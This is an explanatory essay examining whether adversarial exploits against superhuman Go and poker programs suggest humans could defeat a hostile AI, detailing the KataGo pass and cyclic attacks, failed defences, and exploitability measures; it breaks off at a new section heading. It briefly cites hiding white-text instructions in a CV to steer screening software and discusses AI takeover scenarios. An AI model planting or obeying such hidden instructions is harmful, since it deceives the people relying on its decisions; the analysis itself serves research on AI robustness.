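# Does beating game-playing AI show that people could defeat an AI in open-ended conflict?

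## What is the argument from beaten game programs, and what does "exploitable" mean?

Computer programs play chess, Go, poker and some video games better than any person. Opponents have still beaten several of these programs by finding a specific weakness rather than by playing better overall. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reported that KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional, lost almost every game to an opponent trained solely to beat it, and that people could learn the winning trick. Some people infer from results like this that humans could defeat a hostile AI much more capable than themselves, because it would have hidden weaknesses too.

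Put that briefly, the inference skips several steps. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Programs that outplay every human at a game have lost to opponents who found a specific weakness.
2. A hostile AI far more capable than people would also have weaknesses of this kind.
3. People, or tools that people built, would find one of those weaknesses in time.
4. Having found it, people could act on it when the conflict came.
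5. Acting on it would decide the conflict in their favour.

Therefore people could defeat such an AI.

An open-ended conflict has no agreed list of moves, no referee, no set end and no guarantee of a second round. Games differ from it in at least five ways, and each difference gives a reason to doubt particular premises of the argument.

| Feature of a game | What it gives the human side | Premises at risk without it |
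|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The program can answer only with legal moves | 4 and 5 |
| Repeated play | A lost game costs little, so the search can go on; small edges add up | 3 and 5 |
| A clear result | Every attempt ends in a score, and a win on the score is a win | 3 and 5 |
| No way to decline a position | The program has to play on in situations it handles badly | 4 |
| Free practice | People can rehearse against the program, or a copy of it, beforehand | 3 and 4 |

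Nothing in the table challenges premise 1, which is a matter of record, or premise 2, which also has serious support. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) asked why the "transformative AI systems of the future" should be free of vulnerabilities if the best Go programs are not. Casper (2020) had already made a stronger claim in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*. His Achilles Heel hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system may hold stable delusions about how to make decisions, which an adversary could use to make it choose in obviously irrational ways. Neither paper goes on to argue for premise 5. Gleave and colleagues worry mostly about the reverse case, in which criminals exploit an AI that runs critical infrastructure or trades on a market.

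A 2026 essay by the blogger kingcnut, *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, applies the Go result to everyday life. It argues that any decision process becomes vulnerable once people notice that an AI controls it almost entirely. For example, a job applicant can hide instructions to the screening software in white text on a CV. The argument seems right for screening software, which has to read whatever arrives and so is in much the same position as a Go program. A hostile AI that could choose what to read and whom to deal with would be harder to exploit.

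### Exploitability as a quantity

Game theorists use "exploitable" in an exact sense that is narrower than the everyday one. A policy is the rule by which a player, human or machine, chooses a move in each situation. It may include chance, such as "play rock half the time". In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The value of such a game to a player is the highest average result that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It equals the lowest average result to which a perfect opponent can hold that player, so it is also what the player can expect when both sides play perfectly. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player would gain by changing policy alone. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least the value of the game against any opponent.

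A best response is the policy that does best against one particular, known policy. Exploitability compares its winnings with the value. Write π for the policy under test, σ for an opponent's policy, u(σ, π) for what the opponent wins on average, and v for the value of the game to the opponent:

**exploitability of π = (the largest u(σ, π) over all possible σ) − v**

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) state the same quantity from the victim's side, as how far the policy's score against a best-responding opponent falls below the value of the game. Where the two seats differ, as with White and Black in chess, they average the shortfall over both seats. The result is never negative, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

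Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do by hand. Let a win count +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this has three pure answers:

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average per round |
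|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |
| Paper | +½ | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| Scissors | −½ | +¼ | 0 | −¼ |

No mix of rock, paper and scissors can beat the best single move, so the best response is to play paper every time. The exploitability of the rock-heavy policy is ¼ − 0 = ¼ of a point per round. Over a hundred rounds, the opponent should be about 25 points ahead. In any single round, though, paper has only a 50% chance of winning, with a 25% chance of a tie and a 25% chance of losing.

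The policy "always paper" has an exploitability of 1, four times that of the policy it beats, because anyone who answers with scissors wins a full point from it every round. In the same way, an adversarial policy, meaning a policy trained only to beat one chosen opponent, can defeat a superhuman program and then lose to a beginner. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0 and cannot be outguessed, but wins nothing on average, even from the rock-heavy player. Timbers and colleagues found the same pattern in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker used in research. A near-equilibrium policy with almost no exploitability won only 30% of what it could have won from a badly flawed opponent. Having few weaknesses therefore doesn't make a player good at profiting from an opponent's weaknesses, which requires knowledge of that particular opponent.

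Playing strength is also separate from exploitability. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched head to head and found them 28 points apart against a learner trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the result rests on one training run per agent, but the theory gives reason to expect some gap.

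Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a way to beat a player. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one very clever line of play would defeat with a program that always resigns. Both lose to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable, although nobody would call them equally good. In chess and Go, which involve no luck or hidden information, exploitability is close to useless for ranking strong players that always answer a position in the same way, because it shows only that some losing line exists. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose looking at how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

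### Four claims under one word

Calling an AI "exploitable" can mean any of four things, which correspond to premises 2 to 5: a weakness exists, someone finds it, someone can use it when it matters, or using it decides the outcome. Some of these can be true without the others, which is easy to miss because all four were true of KataGo.

**A weakness exists.** Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, misjudges some positions that a casual player can read. Many of them are fortresses, set-ups in which the side with fewer pieces cannot win but also cannot be dislodged. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, lists several such variations on a puzzle associated with the physicist Roger Penrose and marks draws that Stockfish fails to recognise. Formal exploitability means only that a weakness exists, because the "largest u(σ, π)" in the formula ranges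 over every possible policy, whether or not anyone will ever think of it.

**Someone finds the weakness.** Researchers can't compute the exact best response to a program in a large game such as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points. Instead, they freeze the program and train a second one against it. This often works. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exploiter trained this way eventually won more than half its games against the policies from every training method in the comparison. But the method can also miss a great deal. Timbers and colleagues tested their learner on a poker policy that matches every bet, an obvious weakness whose size can be calculated exactly. The learner recovered 69% of it, while a search built specially for poker recovered 99%. In chess, their learner beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but made no progress against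 versions with at least twice the training. They don't conclude that the later versions were sound, and instead explain that the learner never stumbled on a first win to learn from. Because a search can miss weaknesses, a failed one is only weak evidence that none exist, and knowing that a weakness exists gives little reason to expect that anyone will find it.

**Someone can use it when it matters.** Anyone can set up a fortress on an empty board, but getting one against Stockfish from the normal starting position is much harder, because Stockfish chooses half the moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over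 99%, for more than 100 moves. But Leela is also a top program, and a human who can see the flaw on a diagram would rarely survive long enough against Stockfish to reach such a position.

**Using the weakness decides the outcome.** Leela's fortress secured a draw in one game, but Stockfish remained one of the strongest chess players in the world. Stockfish is rated about 3700, against a human record of 2882, despite having a weakness that beginners can understand. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues from this that an AI could have gaps people find laughable and still beat them in a fight for control of the future. One chess program cannot establish that much, since a comparable gap did decide games in Go, but it does show that a system with a weakness will not necessarily lose.

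### How people read the Go result

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, published in July 2024, collected reactions after a further study found that three defences for Go programs all failed. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said the result left "a significant question mark" over how to build real-world AI agents that people can trust. Stephen Casper, who had proposed the Achilles Heel hypothesis, called it some of the strongest evidence so far that making advanced models "robustly behave as desired is hard". Adam Gleave, who led the study, said his team had started to describe the programs as "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, similarly said that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

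All four were judging reliability. None said that people could therefore defeat a hostile AI, and Zhang came close to warning against that conclusion. He said the result might "superficially suggest" that humans keep important cognitive advantages, but the more important lesson was how poorly people understand the systems they build.

Others took KataGo's defeat as a reason to doubt the machines' ability altogether. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, wrote that one can never be sure that deep-learning systems will extend what they know to new situations. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Both were speaking of the systems of early 2023. Their reading would also weaken the argument from beaten programs, because if KataGo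 was never superhuman in the sense that matters, its defeat is poor evidence about whether people could defeat an AI that is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares bluntly reject the conclusion. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, "We'd Lose", include the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* They answer "No." They call it "Hollywood logic" to imagine that a superintelligence must have some flaw like "lack of creativity" or "inability to understand love", and say that real AIs show nothing analogous.

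This is a fair reply to films, but it does not answer the argument from Go. KataGo lost because it misjudged large rings of connected stones, a fault that has no counterpart in human psychology and that nobody would have predicted from a theory of what machines lack. Yudkowsky and Soares may mean only that AIs need not have the failings of fictional robots, which a defender of premise 2 can accept. If they mean that advanced programs have no critical weaknesses at all, KataGo is a counterexample, at least in Go. Their "No" may still be correct, but it would need support from premises 3 to 5, which their short answer does not provide.

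Yudkowsky had earlier taken machine-specific flaws more seriously. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but lost the fourth of their five games. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) described the program as probably "superhuman with bugs". He used the term "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but flawed enough for a person to understand, exploit and sometimes defeat, and he allowed that the window might be wider than he had thought. He expected it to matter only for AIs with little or no ability to improve themselves, presumably because a more capable self-improver would find and fix its own bugs. He added that chess programs had left the window years before. The fortress positions suggest that chess programs still have flaws, but he was largely right that people can no longer beat them.

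It is an open question whether an AI system could end its period of vulnerability by repairing itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from Gleave's research organisation FAR AI, grants that a self-improving system might fix itself, but also considers the possibility that even superintelligent systems never become robust against adversaries. In that case, AI systems could constantly exploit one another, settle into a standoff like mutually assured destruction, or reach an explicit agreement. In all three outcomes, the parties that exploit the weaknesses, or hold back from doing so, are other AI systems.

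## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

Both exploits that beat KataGo depend on basic rules of Go. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points touching a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Much of the skill in Go is judging, often many moves ahead, which groups will survive.

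The game ends when both players pass in succession. Each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points it surrounds, and White gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in the experiments described here). Human players usually stop before they have played everything out, agree which stones are dead, remove them and count. Computer matches need rules that work without discussion, and they usually use the Tromp-Taylor rules. In their basic form, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stone borders it. A single dead stone can therefore prevent the opponent from scoring a large territory if the opponent never captures it.

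When players differ in strength, the weaker one may place extra stones, called handicap stones, on the board before the game starts. Two are a large advantage between top players, and nine are an enormous one.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network's two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned to produce both by playing against itself. Training shifted probability towards the moves the search ranked highest, and adjusted the estimated chance of winning towards the actual results of the games.

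The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position, follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position, and has the network evaluate that position. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move c with the highest priority:

**priority of c = V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))**

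Here V(c) is the average winning estimate over the positions examined after c, p(c) is the probability the network gave to c, n(c) is the number of positions examined after c, N is the total number examined from this point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has hardly tried.

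Suppose α is 1 and N is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has a winning estimate of 0.60, a network probability of 0.5 and 60 positions already searched after it, so its priority is 0.60 + 5/61, or about 0.68. Move B has an estimate of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 10 positions searched after it, so its priority is 0.50 + 3/11, or about 0.77. The search therefore looks at B next. When the budget runs out, KataGo tends to play the move it has examined most.

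The formula also suggests why searching longer may not fix a blind spot. If the network gives the crucial reply a probability of one in a thousand, the bonus for that reply is only 0.01 in this example, and the search won't explore it for a long time. V(c) is also an average of the network's estimates, so if the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search repeats the error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself.

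Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines per move. Without search, the 2022 version of KataGo played about as well as a top-100 European player. It passed the best humans at around 64 visits, and at 4,096 it was far stronger than any of them. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

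In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues gave the attacker gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs but could not see the weights. Anyone can download those weights, but the researchers chose this limit to cover cases where an attacker can use a system without being able to inspect its weights. They also assumed that the victim stayed fixed, so KataGo did not learn from the games it lost.

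The attacker was a smaller network of the same general type as KataGo, starting from random weights. It trained by playing many games against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed, because ordinary self-play would have turned it into another Go player. Its training used only the positions where it was the attacker's turn to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The search also had to change. A normal search chooses the opponent's moves in the same way as its own, which is reasonable in self-play but wrong here. Whenever it was KataGo's turn, the attacker's search instead drew a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. The attacker could therefore steer towards a position where KataGo was likely to blunder, even if a sensible player would never make that mistake.

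This prediction is imperfect because it assumes KataGo plays without search. Running KataGo's full search at each of its turns is more accurate, but it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of search steps KataGo takes per move. The researchers used the version without search for training.

A network with random weights almost always loses to KataGo, so an attacker that starts this way has hardly any wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the attacker could begin against an early, weak version and move on to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the final network when it played without search, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search budget, up to 131,072 visits. The attacker also trained on side tasks, such as predicting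 who would own each point at the end of the game, which helped it learn even from defeats.

Both of the attackers the researchers trained beat KataGo but lost to human players, whom KataGo beats. The researchers looked for this pattern because a win over KataGo alone would not have shown that the attacker had found an exploit, since a better Go player would win too.

### The pass attack

The first attacker claimed one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, most of which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as a human well ahead might do. The attacker also passed, which ended the game. The scoring program counted the attacker's corner in full but gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13%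 of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo.

KataGo would have won under human rules, but it lost at the game it had trained for. The researchers had configured it to play by the computer rules, close variants of which were the most common rules in its training, and had switched off the features that make it behave more like a human. The exploit was shallow, though. When KataGo searched just 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. A search that predicted KataGo's replies accurately, but took more computation, brought it back to 88%.

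The researchers stopped the attack with a patch that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo little, if at all. The next experiment was more important: the team repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

The second attacker found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates life and death. It builds a small group and induces KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group, as a human would, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until just before the ring is captured, and losing that many stones at once decides the game.

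This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, around 14% of KataGo's training by the first estimate and 10% by a later one. It won every one of 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. More search helped KataGo, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the pass patch. The attacker also won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the patch, so the exploit did not depend on a side effect of the patch. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, but even with a generous allowance for chance, KataGo would still lose more than half the time with a search budget that nobody would use in a real match.

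The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. Predicting KataGo's replies more accurately did not help either, at least at the search levels the team was able to test. The attacker evidently won with a plan that works against a player with this particular misunderstanding, rather than by out-calculating KataGo. Amateurs who lack the misunderstanding beat the attacker easily. When the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, even novices won against it.

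To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared how the network processed pairs of positions that differed by one stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The processing was much the same until the 26th layer, where a few channels reacted very differently. David Wu has suggested that KataGo learned to judge a group's safety by a local procedure that goes wrong on large groups, but no one has fully established the mechanism.

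The weakness also depended on the version of KataGo. An attacker that beat the final version also did well against one from midway through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one. Earlier in its own training, the attacker could beat that very early version, but the tricks it used then did not work against later ones.

### Other programs and human players

The team next tested the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had beaten top professionals 20 games out of 20. Those rates are low, but the attacker was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponents. A player who loses to amateurs should win essentially no games against ELF OpenGo, so even a few per cent suggests that the programs share a weakness.

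A person was much better than the attacking program at using the exploit against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use the exploit without computer help. On the online server KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any person or machine. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent.

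Pelrine did better than the attacking program, presumably because he understood the idea. The attacker's network had learned what to do against KataGo, whereas he could recognise a ring forming and adapt when a program responded differently. An exploit that people can understand may therefore work against systems that nobody has been able to query.

But he did not discover the idea. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used either exploit. According to premise 3, people, or tools they built, would find a weakness in time. In Go, a tool found the weakness after a large community of motivated people had failed to find it for three years.

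三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that a person can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb". He described using messy moves to lead the AI along until it collapses, even after giving it a nine-stone head start, and said he would certainly have won in 2017 had he known this. The report is a post on a self-publishing platform and names no program version or game, so it is weak evidence about today's programs. Nobody can check his claim about the 2017 match, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. He did have little chance to discover the method then, since he had only three games, no copy of the program and no reason to try such moves.

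### Three attempts to close the hole

The cyclic weakness looked easy to fix because people can explain it to a beginner, Go has a limited set of moves, and KataGo already plays far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and prompted the reactions in Scientific American.

KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original attacker, which at its lowest point won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo for another 1,155 GPU-days, and its win rate rose to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with KataGo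 versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received at least twice as much training on cyclic-attack positions, and beat both.

For the second defence, the team trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. Each new version of KataGo soon learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, and usually every earlier attacker too.

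The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. That could plausibly explain why they fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

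All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
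| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Anyone who used as much compute as KataGo's developers, in the same way, could train an equal player and win half the games. An attacker that wins most games with 5% or 10% of that compute must be using something other than general skill. The 467% in the last row is consistent with this because it includes the compute used to train the original cyclic attacker, from which the new attacker started. The new program took only 563 GPU-days to train, and the additional training needed to beat it took less than that.

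The gift attack, a new idea, exploits Go's ban on moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board. Without this ban, some captures could go back and forth forever. The attacker gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The ban makes that recapture illegal, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such illegal moves, and the sacrifice would have gained nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

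The defences helped, especially when KataGo searched more. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The cyclic attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when that version used 65,536 visits. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, people can still attack that version by hand, but this gets harder the more KataGo searches. The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker against its original, undefended version, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

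Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, but some of their results point to an advantage for defenders. Defending against a known attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as fixing them. Every defence was beaten because the researchers froze the finished program and then gave an attacker as long as it needed. For future work, they suggest a defender that updates while the attacker is still looking, and training methods that pit a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Neither idea has had a comparable test in Go.

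They also ask that a program not lose through blunders an ordinary human player would avoid, and none of the programs meets this standard. In every cyclic game, an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring by capturing the group inside it.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Network design may matter more than the vision-transformer result suggests. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025 conference paper) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It lost 23.91% of games against the original cyclic attacker, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. It also identified more accurately which player owned the stones in a ring.

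This is an improvement in judgement but a weak test of security. Each network played 720 games against the 2022 attacker, which could not adapt, and every game began from one of 24 prepared openings in which the ring was already forming. KataGo's first defence also stopped that attacker, but then lost to its successor. A network that loses nearly a quarter of such games is still vulnerable, and nobody knows how often an attacker trained against it would win.

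KataGo's developers have kept working on the problem. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training against blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025, but one popular network, which users had tuned privately for strength, may lag behind on these fixes. A repair to the official program therefore doesn't reach every copy in use. The release notes up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list experimental support for training transformers and a setting that makes the search examine both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game. The newest version that Tseng's team attacked dates from May 2024. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks, so it is unknown how well they would resist one.

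KataGo has also lost to a human who was given a handicap and more time to think. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match in Seoul. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he received two handicap stones in every game and that, in the deciding game, he had five hours of thinking time while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) says the two stones were worth about 17 points and that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. He lost the first game badly. In the next two, he avoided fights, kept the position simple and kept enough of his lead to win by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

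Shin's result involved no exploit, though it will sometimes be cited as evidence that people can still beat superhuman AI. It measures how much help the best human needs to beat KataGo by sound play when the program is under tight time limits. Pelrine used an exploit and won even after giving KataGo nine stones. The two faced different versions of the program, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is so large that the exploit clearly helped far more than being the best player in the world.

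### What the attack needed

Five conditions made the machine attack possible. Pelrine could do without two of them, the copy to query and the vast number of games, only because a program had already used both to find the exploit he learned. Without that program, he would have needed some other way to discover that rings were worth trying. The other three conditions held for both him and the program.

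| Condition | How the trained attacker used it | Did the human expert do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy to query | Its search consulted KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies | Yes. He worked from game records and could not read the bot's outputs |
| A victim that did not change | KataGo stayed frozen during training; after an update, the old attacker stopped winning until it had trained further | No. He could switch between programs, but none of them adapted to the exploit as he played |
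| Very many games | It trained for 2,223 GPU-days, starting from random play | Yes. He learned from games that the attacker had already played |
| Legal moves known in advance | Both sides could only place a stone or pass, so the search could list every possible reply | No |
| An unambiguous win | The final score told the attacker after every game whether its approach had worked | No |

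## Why does an exploit in poker need many hands to pay off?

A player using the cyclic attack could beat KataGo in a single game. Poker programs have had weaknesses that look just as bad in theory, but a player who knows one can still lose for hours, because what happens in any one hand depends mostly on the cards.

Researchers mostly study heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two. One player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each deal. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the other's bet, or "check" if there is nothing to match) or raise by any amount up to their whole stack of chips. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand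 wins the pot. In the standard research version, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, whatever happened in the hand before, and they swap blinds after each hand.

Poker win rates are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 on average. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable winning margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017).

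### Measuring a weakness from below

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute for the exact best response, called local best response, or LBR. It plays real hands against the program under test and chooses each action in three steps:

1. **Track the hands the program may hold.** There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After each action by the program, LBR multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program would act that way with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
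2. **Look one action ahead.** For each bet it considers, LBR works out how often the program would fold, and which hands it would still hold if it didn't.
3. **Assume no more betting.** LBR supposes that both players check or call until the end, and computes its chance of winning over all the shared cards still to come.

Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, w the chance of winning if LBR calls, f the chance that the program folds to a bet of b, and w′ the chance of winning if it doesn't fold. Folding is worth 0, and the alternatives are worth:

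**call: w · P − (1 − w) · c**

**bet b: f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + b) − (1 − w′) · (c + b)]**

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, checking is free and LBR has a poor hand that wins 30% of the time. Checking is worth 3 big blinds. Suppose also that the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 10 big blinds, and that LBR would beat the rest only 15% of the time. Betting is then worth 6 + 0.4 × (3 − 8.5) = 3.8 big blinds, so LBR bluffs.

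LBR follows the rules of poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. The bound can be loose because LBR is greedy. Against a program that always calls, a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting until all the cards are dealt and then betting everything whenever it is the favourite. LBR won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as its chances passed one half. It did better when Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the early rounds.

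LBR also needs the program's probabilities for every hand it might hold. This is a form of gray-box access that no opponent at a poker table has.

### What LBR found

Lisý and Bowling tested leading entries from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the programs that finished second and third in 2016. Moravčík and colleagues later ran the same test on their program, DeepStack. The table gives LBR's average winnings in mbb when it bet only in the last two rounds, first with two bet sizes (the size of the pot or all its chips) and then with 56.

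| Program | Two bet sizes | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot (second in 2016) | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (third in 2016) | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Full Cards (research program) | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −383 | −775 |

Each competition program could lose more than 3,000 mbb, about four times as much as a player who folds every hand. This was not apparent from the competition, where fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three programs. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head, even though LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

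The losses came from the way these programs simplified the game. Their designers shrank it to around 10^14 decision points by grouping similar hands and modelling only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet an amount outside the model, the program treated it as a nearby amount in the model. If a program rounds a $150 bet down to $100, for example, it will call too often for a bet of $150, and an opponent who notices can bet $150 only with strong hands.

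Unmodelled bets are legal, so they are unfamiliar situations within fixed rules. Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the losses to the grouping of cards than to these bets. Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb to bets that its model almost certainly included, and LBR gained nothing extra from a wider choice of bet sizes.

Full Cards isolates the effect of bet size because it distinguishes every hand but models only the two bet sizes. LBR lost to it when limited to those sizes and won 2,403 mbb when it could use others. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, found the same effect in a game small enough for exact calculation. A program that rounded bets missing from its model to a size it included had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, which fell to 119 mbb when it calculated a new response to the actual bet.

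DeepStack similarly computes a new strategy at each decision from the real cards and pot, using a neural network to estimate what lies beyond its search. LBR lost to it by at least 350 mbb in every setting. That is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross faults of the older programs, but it doesn't show that it has no weakness. Full Cards, for example, beat LBR by 536 mbb when play was limited to Full Cards' own two bet sizes, but an exact calculation still found a weakness of 90 mbb under the same limit.

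In limit hold'em, a smaller game with fixed bet sizes, researchers can compute exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from the best program, and it is less than 1 mbb per hand. Premise 2 of the argument, that a far stronger machine would still have weaknesses, is therefore not guaranteed to hold, because the weakness that remains in this game is too small to be of practical use.

### Two matches against professionals

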